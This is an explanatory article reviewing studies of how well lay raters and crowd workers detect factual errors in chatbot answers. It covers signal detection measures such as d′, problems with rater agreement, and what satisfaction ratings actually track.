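# How well lay raters detect factual errors in AI-generated answers, and what user satisfaction ratings measure

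## What raters are asked, and how error detection is measured

Chatbots and AI search tools answer questions fluently, but some of what they say is false. Developers and researchers ask people to judge the answers, both to find out how often this happens and to improve the next model. Many of these people are lay raters, who have no expert knowledge of the answer's subject. Some are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Lay raters may miss a factual error, which is a statement that is false regardless of what the question assumed or what a cited source says.

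### Who the raters are

Developers use lay raters partly because open-ended text, such as advice on repotting an orchid, can't be marked against an answer key the way a multiple-choice test can. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, described a single overall score from human raters as the de facto standard for judging such text, and noted that developers increasingly train models on these scores too. Lay judgements are also cheap. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, paid crowd workers $3 for judging ten answers. At that rate, the pay for 960 sets of ratings comes to under $300. Lay raters also resemble the public that will read the answers, so they are better placed than subject experts to judge whether readers will find an explanation clear.

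Developers use unpaid judgements from ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component of GPT-5 that chooses which model handles a question learns from several signals, including how often users prefer a response and measured correctness. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a test of a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in those conversations. Because the test relies on user flags, it leaves out errors that no user suspected.

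Researchers who hire crowd workers usually filter them first. Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with a perfect approval record from earlier tasks, while Łajewska and colleagues required more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%. These filters select for diligence but have little to do with knowledge of the subject, and they don't guarantee that a human makes the judgement. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 respondents who had used crowd workers for free-text tasks said they had seen AI-generated responses. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who submit them. One of the clearer signs the respondents relied on was leftover markup formatting, which can't help identify AI-generated ratings on a five-point scale.

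### The questions

A rater may face any of four questions, and they are easy to confuse.

- Is this answer accurate? Hosking and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether each response was factually incorrect, regardless of what the request had said.
- How confident are you that it is accurate?
- How satisfied are you with it? The reply is a satisfaction rating, a single score or thumb for the answer as a whole.
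- Which of these two answers is better? The reply is a preference vote.

The questions about accuracy and confidence both measure perceived accuracy, which is how accurate a rater believes an answer to be, not how accurate it is. Questions about satisfaction and preference do not mention accuracy, so each rater decides how much it should count. In an experiment with planted errors, Łajewska and colleagues measured correctness, confidence and satisfaction separately, each on a four-point scale, whereas many studies collect only one of the three.

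An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A visitor asks a chatbot whether the town museum is a good place for lunch and a look round on Sunday. The chatbot answers, "Yes. It opens at 10 a.m. on Sundays, and its café serves lunch until 3 p.m.," and links to the museum's page of opening hours. The page lists 10 a.m., but the museum moved its Sunday opening to noon last month without updating the page. The café does serve lunch until 3 p.m., but the page has no information about it.

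The opening time is false but has citation support, because the cited page backs the statement attached to it. The lunch hours are true but have no citation support. A rater who has never been to the town will probably believe both, since the times are exact and there is a link, so perceived accuracy is high throughout. Usefulness depends on the reader's plans. The answer is useful to someone who arrives at one o'clock, has a pleasant afternoon and clicks thumbs up, but not to someone who arrives at ten and finds the door locked.

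Raters asked to score factuality separately may not judge it separately. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different request. These responses should score badly for relevance, but the swap made their statements no less true, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality in absolute terms. The raters still gave them lower marks for factuality. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression early and let it affect every rating. The models date from 2023 and include Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command, but this finding is about the raters, and a better model would not obviously change it.

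Telling machine-written text from human text is a different task from detecting factual errors. Łajewska and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained people performed close to chance at the first task, but that result doesn't show whether the same people would notice a wrong date.

### Agreement without correctness

Research teams often check their ratings by whether raters agree. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) object to relying on agreement. They reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who work with them. Agreement bears on reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the measurement is correct, because raters can agree when they all misread the instructions in the same way or share a false assumption.

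Teams settle for measuring agreement because it requires only two ratings of the same answer. Checking validity requires "gold" labels, often an expert's judgements, to stand in for the truth. Harvey and colleagues note that teams without gold labels often take the majority's verdict as a "silver" label and treat it as the truth.

Suppose ten raters read that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. Nine have heard this since childhood and mark it correct. Agreement is high and the silver label is "correct", but the statement is false. Adding another hundred raters from the same population would only make the wrong label look more reliable.

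A majority can also be wrong when the raters share no misconception but each tends to miss errors. If each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of flagging a particular wrong answer, a majority will flag it only 16% of the time.

In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, agreement between raters on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1. They call this good, although it was the lowest figure for any error type (for refusals to answer it was 0.94). Despite this passable agreement, crowd workers in a second experiment reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did on a subset of 300 examples that the researchers labelled themselves. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

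Gold labels can also be wrong, and careful human checks are not necessarily more accurate than a model's. OpenAI used a grading model with web search to count factual errors in GPT-5's answers, then had people check the same claims independently. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people had. However, OpenAI was assessing its own tool, and GPT-5's system card does not describe the checkers' expertise.

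### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

Once researchers have labels they trust, they can measure how well a rater detects errors. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the rater marks as wrong. A rater who marks every answer as wrong has a hit rate of 100%, so H means little without the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of correct answers that the rater marks as wrong.

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate (H), the share of wrong answers a rater flags, with the false-alarm rate (F), the share of correct answers flagged. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as how well listeners detect a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. In this theory, a rater feels some degree of suspicion about every answer and flags those that exceed a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more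 suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap because some true statements sound odd and some false ones sound plausible. A rater with a lower threshold flags more answers of both kinds, so H and F rise together. H can rise while F falls only if wrong and correct answers differ more in how suspicious they seem to the rater.

Two numbers separate these things:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

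The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. Smaller proportions give negative values and larger ones give positive values.

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity. It is the difference between a rater's average suspicion of wrong answers and their average suspicion of correct ones, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell the two apart. The second number, c, measures response bias. It is positive if the rater is generally reluctant to call answers wrong and negative if the rater does so readily.

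For a rater who flags 30 of 100 wrong answers and 10 of 100 correct ones, z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′ ≈ 0.76, and halving their sum and reversing its sign gives c ≈ 0.90. The rater has some ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones but is markedly reluctant to flag errors. The table compares this rater, A, with three others.

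| Rater | Wrong answers flagged, of 100 | Correct answers flagged, of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| B | 65 | 35 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| D | 30 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.43 |

Raters A, C and D have the same hit rate, but C flags at random while D is rather good at telling errors from correct statements. B has almost the same sensitivity as A but catches more than twice as many errors because B flags more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate why this distinction matters with factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies that assume a loss of sensitivity would fail.

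d′ is free of response bias only if raters' suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for correct and incorrect answers. Testing this requires graded judgements rather than yes-or-no ones. Each step on a graded scale acts as a separate threshold, so a four-point accuracy scale yields three pairs of H and F instead of one. Small samples are also a problem, because a rater who sees five wrong answers and flags none has an H of 0 and a z(H) of minus infinity. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of answers of each kind, so 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 6.

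A choice between two answers avoids the threshold because the rater only has to pick the more suspicious one. If the assumptions hold, rater A should be right about 70% of the time when shown one wrong and one correct answer and asked which is wrong. This prediction does not apply to a preference vote, where raters choose the better answer and may knowingly pick the less accurate one for its clarity.

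Readers comparing studies need to check how each one defines a hit and a false alarm. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* defines a hit as true information judged true, and a false alarm as false information judged true. Under these definitions, rater A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.70. Sensitivity is still 0.76, but c flips to −0.90 because it now measures the rater's reluctance to report errors as a readiness to judge information true.

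### When errors are rare

The share of a rater's flags that are right depends on how many of the answers are wrong, even though H and F do not. With 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, rater A raises 40 flags, and 30 of them are right. If rater A judges 1,000 answers with the same skill and only 5% are wrong, the rater flags 15 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 15 of those 110 flags, or about one in seven, are right.

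An error rate of 5% is realistic for recent systems. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release of August 2025, shows at least one major false claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% of those from its predecessor, o3. (Rates depend on the unit counted. For GPT-4o, the chart gives 20.6% of responses but 12.9% of individual claims.) If rater A had judged both models, the share of flagged answers would have fallen from 14.4% for o3 to 11.0% for gpt-5-thinking, a drop of less than a quarter, when the true rate fell by more than three quarters. Rater A would have understated o3's error rate and overstated gpt-5-thinking's by more than a factor of two. Researchers can correct for this if they know H and F. The comparison assumes that the errors left in the better model are no harder to spot.

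When errors are rare, raters can also agree often while missing most of them. Two raters with A's hit and false-alarm rates, working independently on the 1,000 answers, would agree on about 81% of them, though each would miss 35 of the 50 errors. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.02. But kappa can also make agreement look too low. *ragR* (2026), which presents a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, includes a case where two people checked whether 30 statements had support in the documents. They agreed on all but one, or about 97%, but kappa was necessarily 0 because one of them had judged every statement supported. The set had too few unsupported statements for either figure to show whether the two would have caught an error.

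## An experiment that varied errors and sources separately

Researchers who plant errors in answers know which answers are wrong and can control how common the errors are. Łajewska and colleagues did this in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk in September and October 2023. In the errors study, which they call the answerability study, they varied whether an answer was correct and whether it came with a source. In the viewpoints study, they varied how many sides of a topic an answer covered and how evenly it covered them. They concluded that users cannot recognise factual errors but do notice missing viewpoints, and that satisfaction is associated mainly with diversity of viewpoints rather than correctness. The data support the finding on viewpoints fairly well. For errors, they suggest a small effect rather than none, and they don't show whether diversity matters more than correctness.

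### How the errors study worked

The ten questions came from TREC CAsT, a public collection of test conversations for search assistants. They covered topics such as the best bike seat, the permits a food truck needs and why Airbus stopped making the A380. The team picked questions that a search system could easily get wrong because only some of the five most relevant passages contained any of the answer. GPT-3.5 summarised the passages, and the researchers rewrote the summaries by hand into a correct answer and a wrong one. Their methods for introducing errors included swapping names or numbers, reversing a statement and inventing material. They describe these errors as isolated and easy to detect, and expect errors in real conversations to be much harder to spot. Because people wrote the errors, the age of the model matters less than it would in a test of GPT-3.5's own mistakes.

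In one conversation, the user likes hiking and Malbec wine and wants to combine the two. The correct answer recommends Mendoza in Argentina, a city in the Andes with famous vineyards. The wrong answer recommends the Penedès region of Catalonia, with hikes in the Montserrat mountains followed by visits to wineries supposedly known for exceptional Malbec. The wine region and the mountains are real, but Penedès does not produce Malbec. Half the workers who received the wrong answer also received a link to a genuine page about wine tours in Penedès. The page confirms that the region has wineries to visit, so a reader who opens it has to look specifically for Malbec to catch the error.

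Each question had four versions of its answer: correct with a source, correct without one, wrong with a source and wrong without one. Each of the 96 workers rated one answer to each of the ten questions, in a mixture of versions, so nobody saw two versions of the same answer. This gave 960 ratings, or 24 for each of the 40 answers.

Below each answer, the worker picked the best of three one-sentence summaries. The team rejected anyone who failed more than three of these ten attention checks, which test whether a worker has read the answer but not whether they have questioned it. Workers then rated their familiarity with the topic, followed by perceived accuracy, confidence and satisfaction. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, gives the exact wording. The accuracy question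 was "Overall, how factually correct do you find the response provided by the system?" Workers also had to explain their satisfaction rating in writing.

Workers were not asked to look for errors or to judge whether the link supported the answer. The researchers didn't ask about the links because asking would have prompted people to click them. They used the confidence rating to pick up any effect of the source. Workers could open the links but had little reason to. Their pay did not depend on catching errors, and the team set it using the federal minimum wage. At that rate, $3 covers about 25 minutes, or two and a half minutes per answer for reading, the attention check, four ratings and a written comment.

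### How much the errors and sources changed the ratings

The team tested the ratings with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change in the answers had no effect. They treated p-values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

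Łajewska and colleagues write that neither errors nor sources had a statistically significant effect on any of the three ratings, but their table gives p = 0.014 for the effect of errors on perceived accuracy. Łajewska's thesis repeats both the claim and the p-value. The table has a dash in place of the effect size, so the researchers may have dismissed the effect as too small to matter. That would be defensible, but a small effect can still be statistically significant.

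The paper does not give average ratings for correct and wrong answers, so its tables do not show which were rated higher. Wrong answers probably got lower ratings, and anyone can check because the team published the ratings. The table below gives a rough estimate of each difference in standard deviations, calculated from its p-value and the number of ratings, along with the largest difference inside a 95% confidence interval. The estimates treat all 960 ratings as independent.

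| Rating | What varied | Published p | Estimated difference | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Error | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Perceived accuracy | Source | 0.664 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Confidence | Error | 0.244 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Confidence | Source | 0.763 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Satisfaction | Error | 0.306 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction | Source | 0.394 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

If ratings of perceived accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations would be about an eighth of a point on the four-point scale. Assuming that wrong answers got lower ratings, a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer about 55% of the time, with ties split evenly. The figure would be 58% at the upper limit of 0.29, compared with 70% for Rater A in the earlier example, who had a d′ of 0.76.

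These figures somewhat understate how well individual workers could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Some people give nearly everything a 4 and others rarely go above 3, which widens the overall spread of ratings but does not reflect that ability. If such differences accounted for half the variance, the estimate within a single worker would rise from 0.16 to about 0.22, which is still small. The defensible finding is therefore that workers who were not looking for errors, on topics they mostly did not know, gave wrong answers nearly the same marks as correct ones.

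Most ratings of accuracy, confidence and satisfaction were 3 or 4, which suggests a strong response bias. Raters with such a bias can still have some sensitivity to errors, but the researchers did not calculate d′, the standard measure of sensitivity.

### Differences between questions

The average also hides variation between questions. The effect of an error depended on which question the answer addressed (interaction p = 0.002 for perceived accuracy and p < 0.001 for both confidence and satisfaction). The errors therefore seem to have changed ratings on some questions and not on others, or to have changed them in opposite directions. For example, if an error lowered ratings by half a point on three questions and had no effect on the other seven, the average drop would be only 0.15 points, even though workers had noticed something on three of the questions.

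However, they may not have noticed the error itself, because the correct and wrong answers differ in more than the error. The wrong Malbec answer starts with a plan for the trip, first the mountains and then the wineries, while the correct one starts by describing a picturesque city. A worker could prefer either answer for reasons unrelated to where Malbec grows. With only ten pairs of texts, these differences may not average out.

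Workers who said they were familiar with a topic were not detectably better than the rest at telling correct answers from wrong ones (p = 0.96 for perceived accuracy). Familiarity had a small effect on perceived accuracy and confidence and a medium effect on satisfaction, whether or not the answer was right. This was a weak test of whether familiarity helps, because most workers reported little familiarity with most of the topics. Familiarity is also a rough measure of the knowledge needed to spot a particular error, since someone can know a good deal about hiking and wine without knowing which grapes grow in Catalonia.

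### What the source comparison can show

Every correct answer came with a valid source and every wrong answer with an invalid one, which was either a broken link, a page that did not support the answer, or a page whose content did not match its name. The study therefore can't show whether a valid source makes a false statement more believable, or whether an invalid source casts doubt on a true statement.

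This pairing could also hide an effect. If most workers trust any answer with a link a little more, while a few click, find that the page does not support the answer and rate it much lower, these reactions would at least partly offset each other in the ratings of wrong answers. The team tested whether the effect of a source differed between correct and wrong answers and found no significant difference for any rating, but the test would miss a modest one. The paper does not report how many workers opened a link. In a later experiment, the group tested whether explanations attached to an answer help people judge it.

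The written comments offer a little more evidence. Workers assessed wrong answers with invalid sources 240 times, but only 11 comments in the whole study complained of an invalid source. They assessed answers without a source 480 times, and 21 comments mentioned that it was missing. Some workers may have noticed and not said so because the prompt was about satisfaction, but few appear to have been thinking about the missing source.

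### Extra data and repeated ratings

The errors study recruited its 96 workers in two rounds. The first 36 supplied 360 assessments, which the researchers used to estimate the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Power was low, so they recruited another 60 workers. They remarked that low power fitted their expectation that users are unlikely to detect hallucinations. But low power only means that a study would probably miss an effect as small as the one assumed. It doesn't support the researchers' expectation, and it is a reason to distrust a null result.

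Looking at the data before deciding whether to collect more also makes false positives more likely. If a team tests at 360 ratings, and again at 960 if the first test finds nothing, its chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level rises from 5% to nearly 9%. This can't explain the null results, but it makes the p-value of 0.014 weaker evidence of an effect. The number of tests weakens that evidence too. The team ran nine tests on the three ratings in this part of the analysis, and if nothing had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower about 12% of the time. But the team designed the study to measure the effect of errors on perceived accuracy, so a low p-value for that effect deserves more weight than an unexpected one elsewhere.

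The treatment of repeated ratings is another weakness. Standard ANOVA assumes that ratings are independent, but each worker supplied ten, all influenced by that worker's generosity and tastes. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how much this can matter. They had 60 crowd workers rate computer-written summaries, fitted a statistical model to the ratings, and used it to simulate studies in which all the summarising systems were equally good. A standard test at the 0.05 level should find a difference in 5% of such studies. It found one in about 40% when only three raters judged everything, and in about 8% with 60 raters. Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between individual raters and texts, or averaging each group of related ratings before testing.

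Łajewska and colleagues cite this work as their reason for limiting each worker to one set of ten answers in each study, but they describe only an ordinary ANOVA with no term for the worker. The omission could have distorted the results in either direction. Each worker rated both correct and wrong answers, so a generous worker raises the marks of both. Leaving generosity out of the model adds noise and makes a real effect harder to detect. Workers may also differ in how much an error bothers them, and leaving that out makes the average effect look more certain than it is. The published tables don't show which of these mattered more. With 96 workers, the distortion is unlikely to approach the 40% in the simulation, and a reanalysis of the public data could measure it.

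The small number of questions is probably the more serious limit. Even a perfect analysis of these 960 ratings would mainly describe ten questions and the errors one team wrote for them. All 600 ratings in the second run went to the same 40 answers. Steen and Markert found that, in comparisons between systems, a fixed number of ratings gives more statistical power if each rater judges different texts than if several raters judge the same ones. By that reasoning, it would have been better to have the extra workers rate answers to new questions. The researchers who ran the experiment also suggest that more questions might reveal an effect of factual correctness on satisfaction.

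### The viewpoints study

For the viewpoints study, the team chose ten other questions from the same collection, all on broad or disputed topics such as social security and the labelling of genetically modified food. They wrote three versions of each answer. For a question about Watergate's effect on President Nixon's legacy, one version describes the damage to his reputation and its later partial recovery. Another focuses on the damage and mentions his achievements only in passing, and the third covers only the damage. Twenty-seven workers gave 270 assessments, rating how diverse the viewpoints were, how transparently the answer presented them, how balanced the answer was and how satisfied the workers were with it.

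These workers did notice the difference, and the diversity of an answer affected all four of their ratings, with p-values below 0.001. The effect on the diversity and transparency ratings was medium, which on the team's scale means it accounted for 6% to 14% of the variation. The effect on balance and satisfaction was small. By comparison, the p-value of 0.014 in the errors study implies that errors accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in perceived accuracy. Like the errors analysis, the viewpoints analysis doesn't account for which worker gave each rating. This matters more with 27 workers, but effects this clear would probably remain in a model that did.

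It is harder to tell whether workers responded to the number of viewpoints or to the balance between them. A full design would have four combinations of diversity and balance, but the study has three, because an answer with one viewpoint can't divide its space evenly among several. The published analysis still treats diversity and balance as separate factors. It reports p = 1.000 for balance in all four tests, which looks like a by-product of the missing combination rather than evidence that balance has no effect. A direct comparison of the two Watergate answers that mention more than one side would have been more informative.

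A missing viewpoint might be easier to notice than a false statement for several reasons. A reader can see from the text alone that an answer about Nixon contains only criticism, but needs outside knowledge to tell that the Penedès region produces no Malbec. The rating questions also asked directly about different viewpoints and balance, which the flawed answers lacked. Finally, PhD students had read the sources for twelve candidate questions and rated the diversity and balance of each version, and the researchers dropped questions where the intended differences were not clear. The errors study had no such screening, so nobody outside the team had confirmed that an informed reader would catch each error.

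### What satisfaction went with

In the errors study, people who thought an answer was accurate tended to be satisfied with it. Satisfaction correlated with perceived accuracy at 0.63 and with confidence at 0.66, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an earlier study by Scholer, Sanderson and colleagues, people judged answers to their own questions, and their ratings of relevance, correctness and completeness also correlated considerably with how useful they found the answers.

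Correlations like these relate satisfaction to perceived accuracy, not actual accuracy, and they may overstate even that relationship. The same worker gave all the ratings within a couple of minutes, so a habit of giving high marks, or a general impression like the one Hosking and colleagues suspected in their raters, would push the ratings up or down together.

Even if the correlation of 0.63 reflected a real influence of perceived accuracy on satisfaction, the errors would have changed satisfaction only slightly through that influence. A difference of 0.16 standard deviations in perceived accuracy would become a difference of about 0.10 in satisfaction, which a study with 960 independent ratings would detect only about a third of the time. So these workers may have cared about accuracy even though errors had no significant effect on their satisfaction. One would expect that result if they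 cared but mostly failed to notice the errors, which is also how Łajewska and colleagues interpret it.

The comments support the view that workers cared. The researchers read all 960 comments from the errors study and agreed on a set of themes, and one team member labeled each comment. They then counted how often praise for a particular quality came with a satisfaction rating of 3 or 4.

| Quality praised in the comment | Comments | With high satisfaction |
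|---|---|---|
| Fluency, coherence, naturalness, detail or logic | 185 | 178 |
| Factual correctness | 133 | 126 |
| Completeness | 100 | 99 |
| Presence of a source | 64 | 53 |
| Agreement with the answer | 60 | 59 |
| Usefulness | 35 | 33 |
| Credibility of the source | 23 | 18 |

Workers wrote these comments to explain their satisfaction ratings, so praise of nearly any kind would accompany a high rating. Praise for factual correctness did so 95% of the time, compared with 96% (178 of 185 comments) for fluency and the qualities grouped with it. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence that fluent writing makes people satisfied. It would be more useful to know how many of the 133 comments praising correctness were about wrong answers, but the paper does not report this.

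Complaints are harder to interpret. In the viewpoints study, participants said in 64 comments that an answer lacked diversity. The researchers report in one sentence that 43 of these comments came with high satisfaction, and in the next that the same 43 came with low satisfaction. Their description of how they counted implies that "low" is correct. If the errors study counted comments the same way, only 60 of its 156 comments about missing information came with low satisfaction, so most people who found an answer incomplete were content with it anyway. The researchers also treat fluent, relevant comments as a sign of careful work, though by autumn 2023 a chatbot could have written some of them.

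The claim that satisfaction follows diversity rather than correctness relies on comparing the two studies. In the viewpoints study, satisfaction correlated more strongly with perceived diversity (0.72), transparency (0.73) and balance (0.79) than it correlated with perceived accuracy or confidence in the errors study, and changing the diversity of an answer measurably changed satisfaction. But the studies used different questions and asked workers to rate different qualities, and only the viewpoints answers were screened. The sizes of the changes to the answers can't be compared either, because they have no common unit. Cutting an answer about Nixon down to a single viewpoint alters most of its text, while a wrong wine region may alter a few words. To find out which flaw lowers satisfaction more, researchers would have to vary correctness and diversity within the same set of answers, which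 neither study did.

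## How often people notice errors, and what makes errors easier to notice

The crowd workers who read about Malbec in Catalonia gave wrong answers nearly the same marks as correct ones, but other experiments have produced very different results. In a pilot test for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only one of 21 people identified a planted factual error. In a laboratory experiment in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 people judged 84% of sentences correctly. Differences between the tasks explain much of this spread. People notice more errors when the errors are large, when they know the relevant fact, when something prompts them to look, and when checking takes little effort.

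### Slight and gross fabrications

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, varied the size of the falsehood. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write a genuine answer, a slight fabrication and a gross fabrication for each. They checked the genuine answers by hand. To get the fabrications, they told the model that it was playing a game it could win by fabricating, and asked for subtle changes in one version and conspicuous changes in the other. When the question was about the colour of the Sun seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the slight fabrication was pale violet, and the gross fabrication was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies keep this a closely guarded secret.

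Each of the 419 participants saw 18 answers in random order: six genuine, six slightly fabricated and six grossly fabricated. No participant saw two answers to the same question. They could like, dislike or share an answer before rating its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The average ratings were 3.99 for genuine answers, 3.21 for slight fabrications and 2.43 for gross ones. But by the researchers' count, participants detected only 28.6% of the slight fabrications and 52.9% of the gross ones, and recognised 72.3% of the genuine answers as genuine.

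These results seem to conflict. Participants rated slight fabrications more than three quarters of a point lower than genuine answers, but one way of calculating sensitivity implies that they couldn't tell the two apart. That calculation counts every genuine answer a participant failed to recognise as a false alarm, which gives a false-alarm rate of 27.7% and a sensitivity (d′) of 0.67 for gross fabrications and 0.03 for slight ones.

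The explanation is in the paper's appendix, which has a separate column for answers participants were unsure about. Subtracting these gives the share they got wrong outright.

| Answer | Judged accurate | Unsure | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 72.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Slight fabrication | 47.9% | 23.6% | 28.6% |
| Gross fabrication | 25.0% | 22.1% | 52.9% |

The researchers don't define "unsure", but the average ratings fit a scheme in which 1 and 2 count as inaccurate, 3 as unsure, and 4 and 5 as accurate. If so, the d′ of 0.03 was calculated with two different thresholds. A fabrication counted as flagged only if it was rated 1 or 2, but a genuine answer also counted as flagged if it was rated 3. If only ratings of 1 and 2 count as flags for both, d′ is 0.82 for slight fabrications and 1.46 for gross ones. If 3 counts as well, d′ is 0.64 and 1.27. Participants could therefore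 tell slight fabrications from genuine answers about as well as rater A in the earlier example, who had a d′ of 0.76, and they were about as reluctant to call anything wrong.

Without a warning, participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated 25.3% of slight fabrications and 48.4% of gross ones as inaccurate, compared with 8.3% of genuine answers. They therefore called slight fabrications inaccurate about three times as often as genuine answers, and gross ones nearly six times as often. Nahar and colleagues describe this detection as at or below chance. They don't give the chance level, but apparently took it to be 50%. Someone choosing at random on the five-point scale would pick 1 or 2 only 40% of the time, and these participants rarely used the bottom of the scale. The 8.3% rate for genuine answers is the right baseline, because people who couldn't tell the difference would call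 fabrications and genuine answers inaccurate equally often.

People may also have noticed more slight fabrications than the low figure suggests. They rated the whole answer, and a slight fabrication keeps much of the genuine text, so someone who spotted the false detail could reasonably give the answer a 3 or even a 4. Other slight fabrications agreed with popular belief. In the genuine answer to a question about Napoleon's height, he is about 5 feet 6.5 inches tall, only slightly below average for his time. The slight fabrication makes him 5 feet 4 inches and notably short, which is how many people already picture him. The gross one makes him 7 feet 2 inches, which a reader can doubt without knowing any history. To doubt the slight one, a reader would have to know that the popular belief is wrong.

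Based on the table, a randomly chosen rating of a genuine answer would beat one of a slight fabrication about 64% of the time and one of a gross fabrication about 78% of the time, with ties split evenly. For the errors that Łajewska and colleagues planted, the figure was roughly 55%. Several differences could account for the gap. Nahar's participants didn't have to rate their satisfaction or write a comment, and two thirds of what they read was false, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. According to the paper's ethics statement, they also knew that the texts were machine-generated and could include fabrications.

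### The effect of a warning

With every answer, 212 of Nahar's 419 participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The wording came from the notice ChatGPT displayed in September 2023. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for participants who did not see the warning and the second is for those who did.

| Answer | Average rating | Judged inaccurate | Disliked | Liked |
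|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 → 4.00 | 8.6% → 8.0% | 10% → 10% | 71% → 71% |
| Slight fabrication | 3.29 → 3.13 | 25.3% → 31.8% | 25% → 30% | 55% → 49% |
| Gross fabrication | 2.56 → 2.30 | 48.4% → 57.4% | 44% → 52% | 36% → 32% |

The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of fabrication but did not change those of genuine answers, so it did more than make people more suspicious. If it had only lowered their threshold for calling an answer inaccurate, by enough to produce the rise for slight fabrications, the false-alarm rate should have risen from 8.6% to about 12%, but it did not rise. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for slight fabrications and from 1.32 to 1.59 for gross ones. The most likely explanation is that people who saw the warning read more carefully or thought harder about what they already knew.

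The effect was small, though. Participants who saw the warning still missed more than two thirds of the slight fabrications. They disliked more of the false answers, but the fall in likes was not statistically significant and sharing did not change. They still liked almost half of the slight fabrications. The median participant finished in under 16 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people respond after months of seeing the same warning under every reply.

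### Medical and programming answers

Nahar's questions covered things most adults have at least heard of. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used questions that patients had sent to doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. GPT-3 answered 150 of them, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, no or maybe. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Then 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

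Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. For high- versus low-accuracy answers, this gives a d′ (a measure of how well participants told them apart) of about 0.5 and shows a strong tendency to call answers valid. On five-point scales, low-accuracy answers scored 4.06 for trustworthiness and 3.77 for completeness and satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.03 for high-accuracy ones. Participants also imagined themselves as the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice. These ratings averaged 3.85 for low-accuracy answers and 4.00 for high-accuracy ones, and did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

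In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor answered no. The condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a tube that drains the air. A reader who doesn't already know this would see nothing wrong with GPT-3's cautious answer.

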